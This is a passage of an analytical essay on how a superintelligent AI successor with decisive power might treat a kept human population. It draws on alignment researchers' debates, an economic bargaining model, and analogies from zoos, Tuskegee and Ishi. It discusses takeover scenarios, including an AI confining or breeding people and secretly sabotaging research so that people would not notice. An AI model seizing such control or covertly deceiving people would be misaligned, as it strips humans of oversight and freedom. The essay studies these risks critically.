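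A successor with a very weak motive might also satisfy it with as few resources as possible. If it would use no more than a trillionth of its resources, it might upload people, which many of them would count as death. Greenblatt mentions other ways a slightly motivated AI could fail them. It might be impatient, or caught in an industrial race with other AIs, or it might never get round to helping, as human organisations rarely get round to very small priorities.

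### Would slight caring survive the pull of a galaxy?

A billionth of 4 billion galaxies is four galaxies, and a galaxy like ours has a hundred billion stars. But one commenter on Greenblatt's notes thinks the whole argument fails, because caring slightly about something doesn't mean giving it a small share of what you have. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents doesn't spend 1% of his money on apples; he buys only peaches. An AI that cared slightly about people might likewise prefer a world with them to the same world without them, but prefer an extra galaxy to keeping them.

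The disagreement is about what slight caring means, and two formulas bring it out. Suppose the successor's satisfaction is

*(1 − ε) log x + ε log h*

where x is what it spends on its other goals, h is what it spends on people and ε is a very small number. It will then spend the share ε on people, however rich it becomes. With ε at a billionth, they get the four galaxies. But suppose its satisfaction is

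*x + b·s*

where s is 1 if it spares the Earth and 0 if it doesn't. It will spare the Earth only if b, the value it puts on doing so, exceeds the value of what it gives up. Growing richer doesn't help. It could make things worse, since a more advanced successor can do more with the same matter.

Greenblatt means something like the first kind of caring, although he says it doesn't depend on diminishing returns, which the logarithms build in. He means that the agent actually gives up a little of what it wants when a decision comes up. In his view people do this all the time, and even those who lean towards utilitarianism wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

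His critics reply that humans work this way, but that there is little reason to expect the same of AIs trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for results. One critic estimates that the matter needed to keep one person in minimal comfort could instead be used to perform about 10^39 calculations a second. All of today's computers together would need around 3 billion years to do what that matter could do in one second.

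Greenblatt thinks there is only about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He relies more on trade, in which aliens or other distant agents give AIs something in return for human survival. But one critic points out that such buyers might prefer a pleasant zoo, or a perfect copy in storage, to people running their own lives. Another commenter asks why an imitation that takes fewer resources wouldn't do, as a plush toy does for a child who wants a pet. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something that people considered as bad as death.

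Nobody knows which formula would describe a successor, but in both, the human share comes from a term for people that is zero in the pure case. If ε or b is zero and nobody else provides for people, they get only what makes them useful, even if giving them more would take very few resources.

### Being useless might be safer

Nesov draws the opposite lesson from farms. Farmed animals suffer as a side effect of the processes that extract something useful from them, and he thinks the same was true of conquered peoples and lower classes. A technologically mature superintelligence would have no use for humanity, so it would have no reason to exploit people or keep them in bad conditions.

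It would also have no reason to keep people unless it cared about them. Nesov accepts this and says his argument needs what he calls minimal alignment, meaning that the AI cares just enough not to let humanity die out when saving it would take trivial effort. He compares this with how people might feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses that they could spare with no risk and almost no effort. He thinks learning from human writing might give an AI that much concern.

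If a successor gave people more than its purposes required, they could live very well. A superintelligence would be limited only by matter and energy, not skill, so it could make the best possible use of whatever allowance it gave them. But people would lack power. They could never increase the allowance, and no human mind could grow to match the minds in charge. The AI might make people harmless by denying them direct access to the physical world, without altering what they could think. Nesov roughly estimates a 20% chance of extinction, a 2% chance that humanity gets a large part of the reachable universe, and a 1% chance of a future warped against people's considered wishes, with most of the remaining probability on comfortable powerlessness.

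This isn't a case of keeping people for instrumental reasons. All the good treatment comes from final concern, and usefulness could only get in its way. If *a* is the weight that a successor gives to people's welfare, W(q), the stopping point in the model becomes

*R′(q) + a·W′(q) = C′(q)*

In the backup crew example, suppose again that costs are a hundredth of their old level, and that slight concern makes each improvement worth 1 extra unit to the successor. The old now get their care. But elections still lose the successor 2 units, and concern adds only 1, so the crew still can't vote. People in this example are worse off for being useful, because a successor with the same slight concern and no need of a crew would lose almost nothing by letting them vote, provided they were no threat to it.

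Humans treat animals in much the same way. They spend far more than a millionth of their resources on protecting animals, and far more than that on eating them.

Nesov may be too quick to say that a mature AI would have no use for people. One commenter suggests that people would still have signalling value. Another thinks the balance is fragile, because a little less concern for people would mean extinction and a little more would mean real power-sharing. If keeping people alive takes as few resources as Nesov and Greenblatt think, the range between those outcomes is wide, because an AI that cared enough to give people almost any share of its resources would give them enough to survive. But that might not save the people now alive, since Nesov concedes that a stingy enough AI could let them die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives.

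### What would slight kindness look like?

Soares and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, debated whether an AI would be even slightly kind. Christiano defined kindness as spending some share of one's resources on helping weaker agents get what they want. He estimated that humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, spend more than a millionth of their resources this way, and he found it odd to be confident that AIs would spend less than a trillionth. He thought their preferences would probably be a jumble like ours, with many ways for some kindness to arise, and that almost nothing would select against such a small amount. AIs also learn by imitating people, and their training rewards them for being nice.

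Soares was less impressed by the human example. His earlier essay *Niceness is unnatural* argues that many other traits could have served our ancestors as kindness did. An AI might learn to get along with people through one of those traits instead, and stop when it no longer needed people.

Soares's main objection to Christiano was that there are many ways to satisfy somebody's preferences, and most of them are bad for the person. An AI might grant people's wishes in ways that only the most careful wishers would survive. It might have to decide whether a baby wants to grow up. Or it might prefer something close to kindness over kindness itself. Soares said he might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship.

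Christiano thought that this made kindness sound far more delicate than it is. He argued that if you try to help someone and they hate what you are doing, you try something else, and that you can notice they would rather not be killed without a complete theory of what is good for them. By the end, Soares had moved a little towards the view that a badly designed AI might keep humans and warp them in some way it liked, but he still thought it much less likely that the AI would serve their considered wishes.

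*Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, also from the book's website, describes what such warping might involve. People who want to preserve nature fight for pandas and neglect the giant earwig. If they could, many would alter the screwworm fly, whose larvae eat living animals, so that it caused less pain. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might make similar corrections, such as breeding people without loneliness or without music.

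Christiano's reply works only if the successor listens to what people say about their treatment. Human carers often do, but they have probably learned a good deal about how to care from living among people who can complain, leave or take them to court. A kept population could complain but not leave or go to court. If the successor cared about human happiness, or about some ideal version of humanity, it might treat the complaint itself as a problem to correct.

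### Bargaining with something that could take everything

People might get better terms if they had something the successor could not just take. Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, explores this in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025). His ASI does not care about people and wants their zinc to make paperclips. He starts with a case where governments can punish the ASI, so it buys the zinc. He then removes that protection and looks at three worse situations.

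In the first of these, several equally strong ASIs control different areas, and people can move part of their zinc production from one area to another. The local ASI can take everything now, for a gain of S, but then people leave and it collects only s in each later period. Or it can skim a moderate amount, T, every period, and people stay. If δ is what one unit in the next period is worth to the ASI today, skimming pays when

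*T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)*

and this simplifies to

*δ(S − s) ≥ S − T*

Suppose taking everything brings 100 now and 20 a year afterwards, while skimming brings 60 a year. The ASI will skim as long as δ, the value it places on a gain next year relative to the same gain now, is at least 0.5, so only a very impatient ASI would take everything.

If people are trapped with a single ASI, the same inequality applies for a different reason. If the ASI took everything people produced, they would have no incentive to produce more than a little, so a patient ASI would tax them and leave enough to keep them working. Economists call this an encompassing interest, since a ruler who takes a share of all output gains when the economy does well. Thompson thinks an ASI would be patient because it could be backed up and would have no natural lifespan. It might promise fixed taxes and fair procedures to encourage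 people to produce more. He says a slave-owning ASI would likewise provide food, healthcare and education if doing so raised its long-run income.

In the last situation, the ASI has only one chance to deal with people. They respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing. The ASI must then pay in advance for zinc that doesn't exist yet. It will do so if

*β ≥ I/E*

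where I is its gain from ignoring people, E is its gain from trade, and β is what a gain in the second half of the deal is worth to it at the start. If ignoring people is worth 40 and trade is worth 50, β must be at least 0.8.

If Thompson's symbols mean the same thing throughout, his payoffs contradict his conclusion that humanity's welfare worsens with each situation. People lose the same amount when a patient ASI skims as when it taxes, and being trapped hurts them only if the ASI is impatient. The situation he calls the bleakest is the best of the three for people, because it lets them refuse to produce. If a patient ASI trades with them on credit, they get their highest possible payoff, the same as when governments could punish it. Even if it ignores them, they do better than people who pay its taxes.

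A successor with decisive power could probably overcome that refusal. It could threaten people, addict them or breed them to enjoy mining, and Thompson's remarks on slavery allow for forced work. A promise of fixed taxes would protect people little if nobody could enforce it. If the successor were a civilisation of competing AIs, people might still be able to flee from one to another, but only if the other wanted them.

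The model also assumes that people can produce something the successor would rather not make itself. Thompson defends this with comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by buying from somebody who is worse than you at everything, because it frees you for more valuable work. But the principle applies to trading partners who keep what they own. Suppose one person produces a unit of zinc a day, and machines using the same land and sunlight would produce five. A successor that could take the land would lose four units a day by leaving the person there. A more patient successor would have more reason to take the land, because it would give more weight to a future in which it can expect to have better machines.

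The argument works better for things that are hard to take by force. A judge can be forced to give a verdict but not an honest one, and nobody can be forced to have an original idea. People kept for their opinions or inventions could hold something back, and the successor might have to treat them decently to get it. A caretaker crew kept to restart the machines would have less bargaining power. They could refuse, but only after the successor had failed, and it would have had all the years before that to make sure they wouldn't.

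## What has happened to people and animals kept for others' purposes?

No AI has kept a human population, but humans have long kept animals, and sometimes other humans, for display, breeding and research. These cases show what can happen when people or animals have to live in whatever way serves their keepers' purposes, though we can't be sure from them what an AI successor would do.

### Longer lives in zoos

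Zoos are a fairly kind example. The animals are useful because visitors pay to see them, biologists study them and breeding programmes keep rare species in reserve, but most of their keepers are probably fond of them too.

Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues (2016), in *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits*, tested the common belief that animals live longer in zoos. They compared zoo records of births and deaths for 59 mammal species with published figures for wild populations. They measured longevity as the age by which 90% of the animals that reached their first birthday had died. This age was higher in zoos for 84% of the species.

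Species that breed early and die young gained the most lifespan in zoos, because zoos protect them from the predators, fights and diseases that kill them in the wild. Species that mature late and have few young gained less, and some lived slightly shorter lives than in the wild. Humans mature very late and usually have one baby at a time. If they followed the same pattern, protection alone would lengthen their lives only a little, though a successor that could cure the diseases of old age might extend them a great deal.

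The measure starts at the first birthday, so it excludes infant deaths, including those of young males that zoos cull to control numbers. Tidière and colleagues also had to leave out recent generations because many of those animals were still alive. So for long-lived species, their results mostly reflect how zoos treated animals decades ago.

Animals can live longer in zoos than in the wild and still be less healthy. According to *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins*, half of king penguins in zoos live to nearly 21 years, compared with 13.5 in the wild, but chemical marks on their DNA suggest that their bodies age faster. Great apes in zoos also tend to outlive wild ones, but *Global Data From Great Ape Zoo Populations* reports that many are overweight.

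### Elephants

Elephants seemed to be a clear exception. *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants* (Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues, 2008) compared 786 female elephants in European zoos with two large populations, one living wild in Kenya's Amboseli National Park and one working in Burma's timber industry. The table gives the age by which half of each group had died, excluding stillbirths and premature births.

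| Females | Median lifespan in years |
|---|---|
| African, born in zoos | 16.9 |
| African, Amboseli, all deaths | 35.9 |
| African, Amboseli, without deaths caused by humans | 56.0 |
| Asian, born in zoos | 18.9 |
| Asian, born in captivity in the timber industry | 41.7 |

An Asian elephant pregnant for the first time in a zoo had a 42% chance of having a calf that lived to the age of one, compared with 83% in the timber camps. Clubb and colleagues suspected stress or obesity, and two of their findings point to the way zoos manage elephants. Asian elephants born in zoos died younger as adults than those imported from the wild, which typically arrived at about three years old, so the harm probably began before birth or soon after it. Moving an Asian elephant between zoos also raised its risk of dying for the next four years. Zoos often move elephants to breed them, so a transfer that helps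 the population may shorten the life of the elephant being moved.

The working elephants were not free either. According to *Taming age mortality in semi-captive Asian elephants*, their death rate rose by 55% for males and 66% for females between the ages of three and four, when people tame them. Wild calves in Amboseli had no such peak. Zoo elephants were therefore dying younger than a group in which captivity also caused some deaths.

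Newer evidence is more favourable to zoos. ZSL (2026), the charity that runs London Zoo, led a study of more than 3,000 zoo elephants worldwide. Life expectancy was up to 21% higher for females and up to 44% higher for males in 1992–2024 than in 1960–1992. In the later period, zoo elephants survived about as well as the Amboseli and timber elephants, and in some comparisons better. ZSL attributes much of the improvement to bigger enclosures, better veterinary care and more attention to herds.

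In *Can an elephant ever really thrive in a zoo?*, Chris Lewis objects that ZSL and the organisation that runs the zoo database paid for the study. Lewis works for Born Free, which wants zoos to stop keeping elephants, so both sides have an interest in the answer. He compares the average life expectancy in zoos, 30 to 40 years, with the maximum age in the wild, which is unfair because the average lifespan is always well below the maximum. But he also points out that infant survival was still worse in zoos for most of the groups, and that the wild figures include elephants killed by people.

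The table shows that leaving out those killings adds 20 years to the median lifespan in Amboseli. Whether zoo elephants have caught up therefore depends on whether zoos should have to match life in the wild as it is or as it would be if people didn't kill elephants. A successor could also choose its standard of comparison. It might truthfully claim that people lived longer under its care than under human governments, with their wars and traffic accidents, but people who had kept control might have reduced those dangers themselves.

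### Pacing

A tiger that walks the same few metres of fence for hours is showing stereotypic behaviour. Biologists first defined this as repetitive, unvarying behaviour with no obvious function. *Zoo Animal Welfare Assessment* gives a newer definition, which adds that the behaviour is caused by frustration, repeated attempts to adapt, or a fault in the central nervous system. In carnivores, it is mostly pacing. *Stereotyped behaviors* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that pigs in bare stalls chew with empty mouths, bite the bars and root at the floor.

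Stereotypic behaviour, such as pacing, is an unreliable measure of a captive animal's welfare. Mason and Latham (2004), in *Can't stop, won't stop*, estimated that over 85 million captive animals showed some form of it. About 68% of the situations that caused or increased it also made welfare worse. Within a bad environment, however, about 60% of the accounts linked an individual's stereotypic behaviour to better welfare, and only about 20% to worse. The repetition may soothe the animal or partly replace something it is missing. The worst-off animal in a row of cages could therefore be the one lying still, and a keeper who judged welfare by how calm the animals looked might miss it.

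Some species pace far more than others in captivity. *Can Zoos Ever Be Big Enough for Large Wild Animals?* summarises the best-known attempt to explain why, a 2003 comparison of 20 carnivore species by Ros Clubb and Georgia Mason. Cats paced for 10.5 to 48% of the time they were observed, depending on the species. Tigers paced for 16.4% of the time, and 32% of their cubs died. Clubb and Mason concluded that species that range widely in the wild do worse in captivity, which suggests that zoos should give them more space.

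Bandeli, Mellor and colleagues (2023), in *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles*, tested this again with newer data, including 13,518 zoo births. Wide-ranging species still paced more, but their young were no more likely to die. A different measure predicted both problems. Bandeli and colleagues divided the distance an animal travels in a day by the distance round the edge of its yearly range. If the range is a circle of area A, the ratio is

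*daily distance / (2√(πA))*

An animal with a range of 100 square kilometres would have a boundary about 35 kilometres long. If it walked 3.5 kilometres a day, its ratio of daily distance to boundary length would be 0.1. A low ratio means the animal uses a small part of its range at a time and then moves on. Red foxes have a ratio of 1.17, wolves 0.08 and giant pandas 0.04.

The ratio explained 63% of the variation in pacing between species, or 44% without polar bears, an extreme case. It explained much less of the variation in deaths among the young. Bandeli and colleagues had tested a dozen possible explanations, so the weaker result could be partly luck.

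If they are right, these animals lack something other than space. A roaming animal decides when to leave, where to go and where to settle, and pacing may be a frustrated attempt to do so. The animal might need more choice, more novelty or harder problems to solve, and the data can't distinguish between these. Humans are not carnivores like these, but they also move house, change jobs and leave bad company. Giving everyone a large garden might not make up for being unable to go somewhere else.

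### A healthy giraffe

On 9 February 2014, Copenhagen Zoo killed Marius, a healthy giraffe about 18 months old. MPR News' *Copenhagen Zoo euthanizes giraffe despite online protest* (2014) quotes the zoo's explanation that his genes were already well represented in the European breeding programme and that the zoo's herd had no place for him. Staff cut up the body in front of families and fed some of it to the lions.

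Zoo geneticists often measure how closely related the animals in a breeding programme are. The kinship of two animals is the chance that a copy of a gene picked at random from one of them, and a copy picked from the other, both descend from the same copy in an ancestor. The share of the founders' diversity that a population keeps is

*1 − average kinship*

Two unrelated giraffes have a kinship of 0, while a full brother and sister usually have a kinship of 1/4. A giraffe with many relatives in the programme raises the average kinship, so when places are limited, replacing him with one who has few relatives preserves more genetic diversity. The formula does not include his health or whether he enjoys his life.

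The zoo considered alternatives to killing Marius. According to Time's *The Copenhagen Zoo explains its decision to euthanize the healthy 2-year-old beast*, Bengt Holst, the zoo's scientific director, thought contraceptives could damage a giraffe's kidneys and neutering Marius would make his life worse. Two other zoos offered to take him, but one, in Britain, already had plenty of giraffes with his genes, and the other, in Sweden, wouldn't promise not to sell him. Holst said the aim was for animals to have the best possible life for as long as they lived, whether that was two years or twenty.

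He may well have meant it. A zoo can treat its animals well and still kill them when they are no longer useful, and Marius was not a rare case. Science News' *Why was Marius, the euthanized giraffe, ever born?* reports Holst's 2012 estimate that the zoo put down 20 to 30 exotic animals a year. American zoos usually prevent the births instead. A successor that wanted a fixed number of people with varied genes could likewise kill the surplus or prevent births. Most people would much prefer that it prevent births, although the successor would still decide who had children.

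Marius is an imperfect example of a backup because his kind of giraffe was not endangered at the time (National Geographic, 2014). *Advancing evidence-informed practice in modern zoos* reports that 75% of 103 European programmes list insurance against extinction as one of their roles, but only 28% list returning animals to the wild. Some biologists also doubt that zoo populations keep the behaviour they would need if released. Counting giraffes and checking their pedigrees is easier than finding out whether they could cope alone. A successor might make a similar mistake with its human caretakers, maintaining their numbers while they forgot how to restart anything.

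A keeper's need for healthy breeding animals does not guarantee their comfort either. Farmers have bred meat chickens to grow so fast that the parent birds become too heavy to breed well if they eat as much as they want. Farmers therefore ration the parents' food, which keeps them fit to breed but leaves them hungry. *Welfare of broilers on farm* lists prolonged hunger among the problems associated with pacing and repetitive pecking in these birds.

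### Men whom doctors left untreated

In 1932 the United States Public Health Service began a study of about 600 Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. Roughly 400 of them had syphilis, and the rest served as a comparison group. The doctors wanted to know what untreated syphilis does to the body over a lifetime. They told the men they were treating them for "bad blood", a local name for several illnesses.

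The men received free examinations, hot meals on examination days and money for their burials. The burial money helped the doctors get permission for autopsies, which would provide much of the evidence. Oliver Wenger, one of the doctors, wrote in 1933 that "we have no further interest in these patients until they die."

By the late 1940s penicillin was the standard treatment, but the doctors did not offer it to the men because curing them would have ruined the study's data. They had already given local physicians lists of men not to treat, and during the Second World War they got the draft board to exempt participants from the treatment it ordered for other men. The longer the study lasted, the harder it would be for anyone to repeat, which made its data seem more valuable. A government panel reviewed the study in 1969 and advised continuing it.

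The Tuskegee syphilis study ended in 1972, after Peter Buxtun, who had worked for the Public Health Service and complained about the study for years, took the story to a reporter. By one common estimate, 28 men had died of syphilis and another 100 of its complications, but nobody knows the true number. Some of the men had got penicillin elsewhere, so the study wasn't even a reliable record of untreated disease.

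The doctors needed the men to trust the nurse, turn up for examinations and stay in the area, and they paid for whatever achieved this. But they wanted to study the illness, so more money or medical skill would not have given them a reason to cure it. A successor studying grief or civil war would likewise have no reason to end it.

### Ishi

In August 1911 an exhausted man came out of the hills near Oroville, California. Settlers had killed most of his people, the Yahi, and he had spent decades in hiding, the last few years alone. Alfred Kroeber and Thomas Waterman, anthropologists at the University of California, brought him to live in the university's museum in San Francisco. He wouldn't tell them his name, so they called him Ishi, which means "man" in his language.

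The museum paid Ishi as an assistant caretaker. He showed visitors how to make arrowheads and light fires, recorded songs and stories, and taught the linguist Edward Sapir his language. Most of what people know about how he felt comes from *Ishi in Two Worlds* (1961), by Theodora Kroeber, who never met Ishi and married Alfred ten years after Ishi's death. In her account he made close friends and explored the city by streetcar. When a government agent offered him a home on a reservation, he said he would rather grow old in the museum.

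Ishi had a much better life than the men in Alabama, partly because the people studying him needed something different. He could demonstrate a skill or tell a long story only if he was willing to, and they could learn more from a friend than from a prisoner. He chose to stay, but he had very few other options, because everyone he had grown up with was dead.

The work also put Ishi at risk. He had little resistance to city diseases, and the museum exposed him to crowds. By 1915 he had tuberculosis, and Waterman later thought that Sapir had worked him too hard. Ishi died in March 1916. Kroeber, who was in New York, wrote to forbid an autopsy and said that science could "go to hell". Doctors performed one anyway and kept the brain. Although Kroeber seems to have cared sincerely about Ishi, he then sent the brain to the Smithsonian Institution, which held it until 2000, then gave it to the Redding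 Rancheria and the Pit River Tribe for burial.

### Leaving people alone

Governments sometimes try to protect a people by avoiding contact with them. Brazil's agency for Indigenous peoples, Funai, used to seek out isolated groups in the Amazon and make contact. So many died of influenza, measles and other introduced diseases that Funai changed its policy in 1987. It now tries to keep loggers, miners and missionaries off their land, and it avoids contact unless a group is in danger or seeks contact itself. India also forbids visitors to North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants have usually driven strangers away with arrows.

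The policy of avoiding contact with isolated peoples is easy to defend because contact can be so deadly. About half of the Nahua people in Peru died within a few years of meeting loggers in 1984. People on protected land can also hunt, marry, quarrel and worship without an official telling them how.

But isolated tribes that are left alone get no vaccines and no doctor to set a broken leg, and they can't ask for medicine they have never heard of. In *Protecting isolated tribes*, the anthropologists Walker and Hill (2015) argued that small isolated groups are unlikely to survive in the long run and that governments should plan careful contact, with doctors who stay. Survival International, which campaigns for Indigenous peoples, replied that contact has repeatedly been disastrous and that the groups have made clear they want to be left alone.

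A man lived alone for about 26 years in a patch of forest in western Brazil after attackers, probably working for ranchers, killed the rest of his people. Funai, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, was too late to save them, but it protected the land around him, gave him tools and seeds, and respected his apparent wish to be alone. He once shot an arrow that wounded an official who had come too close. In 2022 officials found him dead in his hammock.

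Funai, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, avoids contact with isolated groups for their own sake, so it could send a doctor if they asked for one. An AI successor that left people alone only to observe them would have a reason to refuse, because helping would change what it was observing.

### Who waters the plant?

Control over small matters might affect people's health, which would matter even to a successor that wanted only healthy workers. The best-known evidence comes from *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin, 1976), an experiment with 91 residents on two floors of a Connecticut nursing home.

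On one floor, the manager reminded residents that they were responsible for their own lives. Each could choose a plant to look after and a night to watch a film. On the other floor, he told residents that the staff were responsible for making them happy. They received plants that the nurses watered, and the staff chose their film night. Three weeks later, 93% of the first group had improved overall, compared with 21% of the second.

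After 18 months, 7 of the 47 residents in the first group (15%) had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the second (30%). That would be a surprisingly large effect for a pot plant. But the numbers are small, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one of every eleven experiments. Rodin and Langer originally reported a much stronger result and had to publish a correction. They had also assigned whole floors to each treatment, so a difference between the floors, such as a kinder nurse, might explain the difference in deaths.

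In another experiment from 1976, Richard Schulz arranged for students to visit people in a retirement home. Some residents chose when the visits happened and others were told the times in advance. Both groups did better than residents who had surprise visits or none, and choosing the times seemed to help little more than knowing them. After the visits stopped, the residents who had been able to choose or predict them declined and ended up worse off than the others. If that result is reliable, a keeper that gave people control and later took it away might harm them more than one that had never offered it.

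Larger studies suggest a modest effect on physical health. *Job strain as a risk factor for coronary heart disease* (Kivimäki and colleagues, 2012) combined data on nearly 200,000 European workers. Those who had demanding jobs and little control over them were 23% more likely to develop heart disease over the next seven or eight years. About 1.2% of the workers developed it in that time, so the extra risk was roughly 0.3 percentage points. The study didn't assign jobs at random, and it can't separate the effect of low control from that of heavy demands.

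On this evidence, a successor that needed people to be healthy would have some reason to let them run their own days, but probably not a strong one. It might get most of the benefit by giving them a predictable routine, and it could treat heart disease directly. The case for letting a nursing-home resident choose her own film night, even if it adds nothing to her life expectancy, would have to rest on something other than health.

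### How far can we trust the comparison?

Most of the human keepers in these cases had some concern for the people or animals they kept, beyond their usefulness, and lived among others who could object. British law requires zoos to meet their animals' physical, psychological and social needs. But *Up to Standard?* describes an analysis of inspections from 2005 to 2008 in which 76% of zoos fell short on at least one welfare requirement. In a later analysis of English zoos, an average of 66% fell short on at least one standard. Some of these failures may have been minor, but they happened even though the zoos had inspectors, paying visitors and staff who presumably liked animals.

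Outsiders also ended or reduced some of the worst treatment. The Tuskegee study horrified newspaper readers, and in 1974 Congress passed a law that led to review boards for research on people. Zoos improved their elephant houses in response to pressure from critics and regulators, as well as their own research. A successor with decisive power and no concern for people would face none of this pressure, unless another powerful agent was watching. In that respect, it would probably treat people worse than these cases suggest.

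In another respect, zoos make life under AI successors look worse than it might be. Many zoo animals suffer because keepers don't understand them or can't afford to give them what they need. Biologists have spent decades trying to find out why bears pace, but a successor might quickly work out what causes similar distress in humans. It could also provide better food and medicine than any human keeper. Even human keepers can improve a great deal. *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions mirror historical advances* reports that zoo populations of four marine mammal species, including polar bears, now have life expectancies about 1.7 to 3.6 times those of wild ones.

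Greater ability might have saved many of the elephant calves, since zoos wanted them to live. It wouldn't have saved the men in Alabama, whose doctors already had the cure, or Marius, whom the zoo could easily have fed. Nor would it help factory-farmed hens, since farmers already know how to give them more room. The last three cases are more useful for judging a successor, because it would rarely treat people badly for lack of skill.

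Humans can also understand captivity better than most animals can, and greater intelligence doesn't seem to make confinement easier. *Nature calls* (Mellor, McDonald Kinkaid and colleagues, 2021) compared captive parrot species and found that more intelligent ones tended to have worse welfare. People can suffer in ways that no zoo study measures, such as dreading something years ahead, resenting a comfortable room because the door is locked, or grieving for a future that their grandchildren won't have.

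Understanding can also help people who are kept. Ishi could compare the museum with a reservation and say which he preferred, and people can explain where they hurt, organise themselves and find meaning in conditions they wouldn't have chosen. But a keeper can exploit their understanding by giving them a false explanation, as the doctors in Alabama did. Most of the men they studied did not know they were in a study of untreated disease, so they couldn't object to it.

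The cases also provide little evidence about later generations. Farmers have tried to breed many wild carnivores for fur, and today they mostly keep red foxes and American mink, which Bandeli and colleagues describe as naturally sedentary. Farmers could choose species that coped with cages. A successor would have only humans, but it could breed them selectively for hundreds of years. Unlike Ishi, children born in the twentieth generation of a kept population would not remember living another way, and they might also have inherited temperaments that suited their keeper.

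## Would people kept this way be free?

Letting people run their own days may do little for their health, so the case for it would have to rest mostly on freedom. Six freedoms would matter most to a kept population: moving around, having children, associating with whomever they like, investigating and building things, leaving, and governing themselves. How many of these freedoms people kept would depend on how the successor housed them, and three arrangements cover most of the possibilities.

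- In a managed enclosure, perhaps a domed town of 10,000 people, the successor supplies the food, assigns homes and jobs, and plans births.
- In a sealed reserve, people have a stretch of country to themselves. The successor guards the border and never comes in.
- On a capped Earth, billions of people live much as they do now, with their own countries, companies and elections, but the successor stops them from building advanced AI or anything else that could threaten it.

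### What would the successor prevent?

The table judges the arrangements by non-interference alone, so it counts only what the successor would actually stop people from doing.

| Freedom | Managed enclosure | Sealed reserve | Capped Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | Under the dome, where the successor permits | Anywhere up to the border | Anywhere on the planet |
| Having children | With permission | Unrestricted until the land fills up | Unrestricted for much longer |
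| Association | The successor decides who lives and works together | Free, among few people | Free, except for groups working on banned technology |
| Inquiry and technology | Whatever the job requires | Whatever people can work out, until it threatens the border | Everything below the ceiling |
| Leaving | No | No | No, but people can move between countries |
| Self-government | Minor matters | All internal affairs | Everything except the ceiling |

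People in the reserve would be less free than they look. If the reserve started with 10,000 people, could feed a million and grew by 2% a year, it would be full in about 230 years. After that, people would have to have fewer children or go hungry, even if the successor never used force on anyone.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), most philosophers who define freedom as non-interference distinguish being unfree from merely being unable. If a snowdrift blocks your door, you are unable to go out, but if somebody locks you in, you are also unfree. A bad harvest in the reserve, like the snowdrift, would not in itself make anyone unfree. But there might be empty farmland across the border, and by keeping hungry people off it, the successor would restrict their freedom even if they never went near the border.

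Life on the capped Earth could look very free. A nurse in Lisbon could change jobs, move to Brazil, have four children, join a church or campaign against the government. If only one person in 10,000 ever tried to build something the successor had banned, the ban might never get in anyone else's way. Governments already forbid people to make nerve gas at home, and hardly anyone feels less free as a result. The nurse would face much less interference than people do today under governments that jail their critics.

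The ceiling would still affect people other than the engineers it stopped. Researchers use powerful chips to design drugs and forecast storms, so some patients would die of diseases that people could otherwise have learned to cure. The successor might also enforce the ban secretly. If chip factories kept catching fire and promising experiments kept failing, people might conclude that such machines were physically impossible, without realizing that the successor was restricting their freedom.

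It is harder to judge whether people are free to leave if the successor lets a few of them go. Suppose anyone in the reserve could apply to leave, but the successor released only ten people a year. Each person might seem free to leave, but nearly all of them would have to stay. The philosopher G. A. Cohen made a similar point about workers who could escape their class by starting a business. Each might be free to do it, but only because most of the others didn't, so the workers were unfree as a group.

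### The pet with the run of the house

The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said in 2015 that people would want to be the family pet of AIs and be looked after all the time (Luck 2024, *Freedom, AI and God*). By contrast, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that even a superintelligent AI devoted to human welfare would make people its slaves, simply because of its power over them.

Sparrow relies on the work of Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of freedom as non-domination. The idea goes back to Rome. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, explains that the Romans regarded a slave as completely unfree however much latitude the master allowed, and that modern versions of the theory count any degree of domination as some loss of freedom. In his 1997 definition, one agent dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

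1. It is able to interfere with the other.
2. It can do so arbitrarily.
3. The interference would affect choices that the other is in a position to make.

Interference is arbitrary if whoever interferes can do it at will, without having to respect what the people affected see as their interests. A tax that voters can repeal is not arbitrary, even for those who hate paying it. A successor with decisive power would meet all three conditions.

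Sparrow argues that kindness would not change this. A dictator who interferes only for people's own good still decides what their good is, and they can do as they like only as long as he lets them. Pettit compares people in this position to a horse whose rider lets it go where it pleases but still holds the reins.

People escape domination only if they can dispute a ruler's decisions in public and the ruler has to give way when its reasons don't convince them. Sparrow thinks this ultimately depends on being able to overthrow the government. An AI might consult everybody and do what they asked, but if they couldn't remove it, they would still depend on its willingness to keep doing so. He also considers an AI that could never want to act against people's interests. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and he isn't sure that something with such restricted desires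 would count as an agent.

Sparrow's last step is to apply what Pettit calls the eyeball test. People who don't dominate one another can look each other in the eye without fear or deference, even if one is much richer. Nobody could do this with a superintelligence. Sparrow expects that people would try to please it, as dogs try to please their owners, and that worrying about its reaction would make it hard for them to plan their lives.

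By the standard of non-domination, the successor's power makes people about equally unfree in all three arrangements. If it could turn the capped Earth into an enclosure tomorrow, it would have as much power over the nurse in Lisbon as over a caretaker under the dome. But the nurse can go to Brazil, while the caretaker needs permission to have a baby, so anyone choosing between their lives would also need to know how much the successor interferes in each.

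People also dominate one another. Employers, husbands and police officers can hold unchecked power, and some arrangements might protect people from it much better than others. In a sealed reserve, a woman whose village let husbands treat their wives as they liked could not appeal to an outside court.

### Power used for the right reasons

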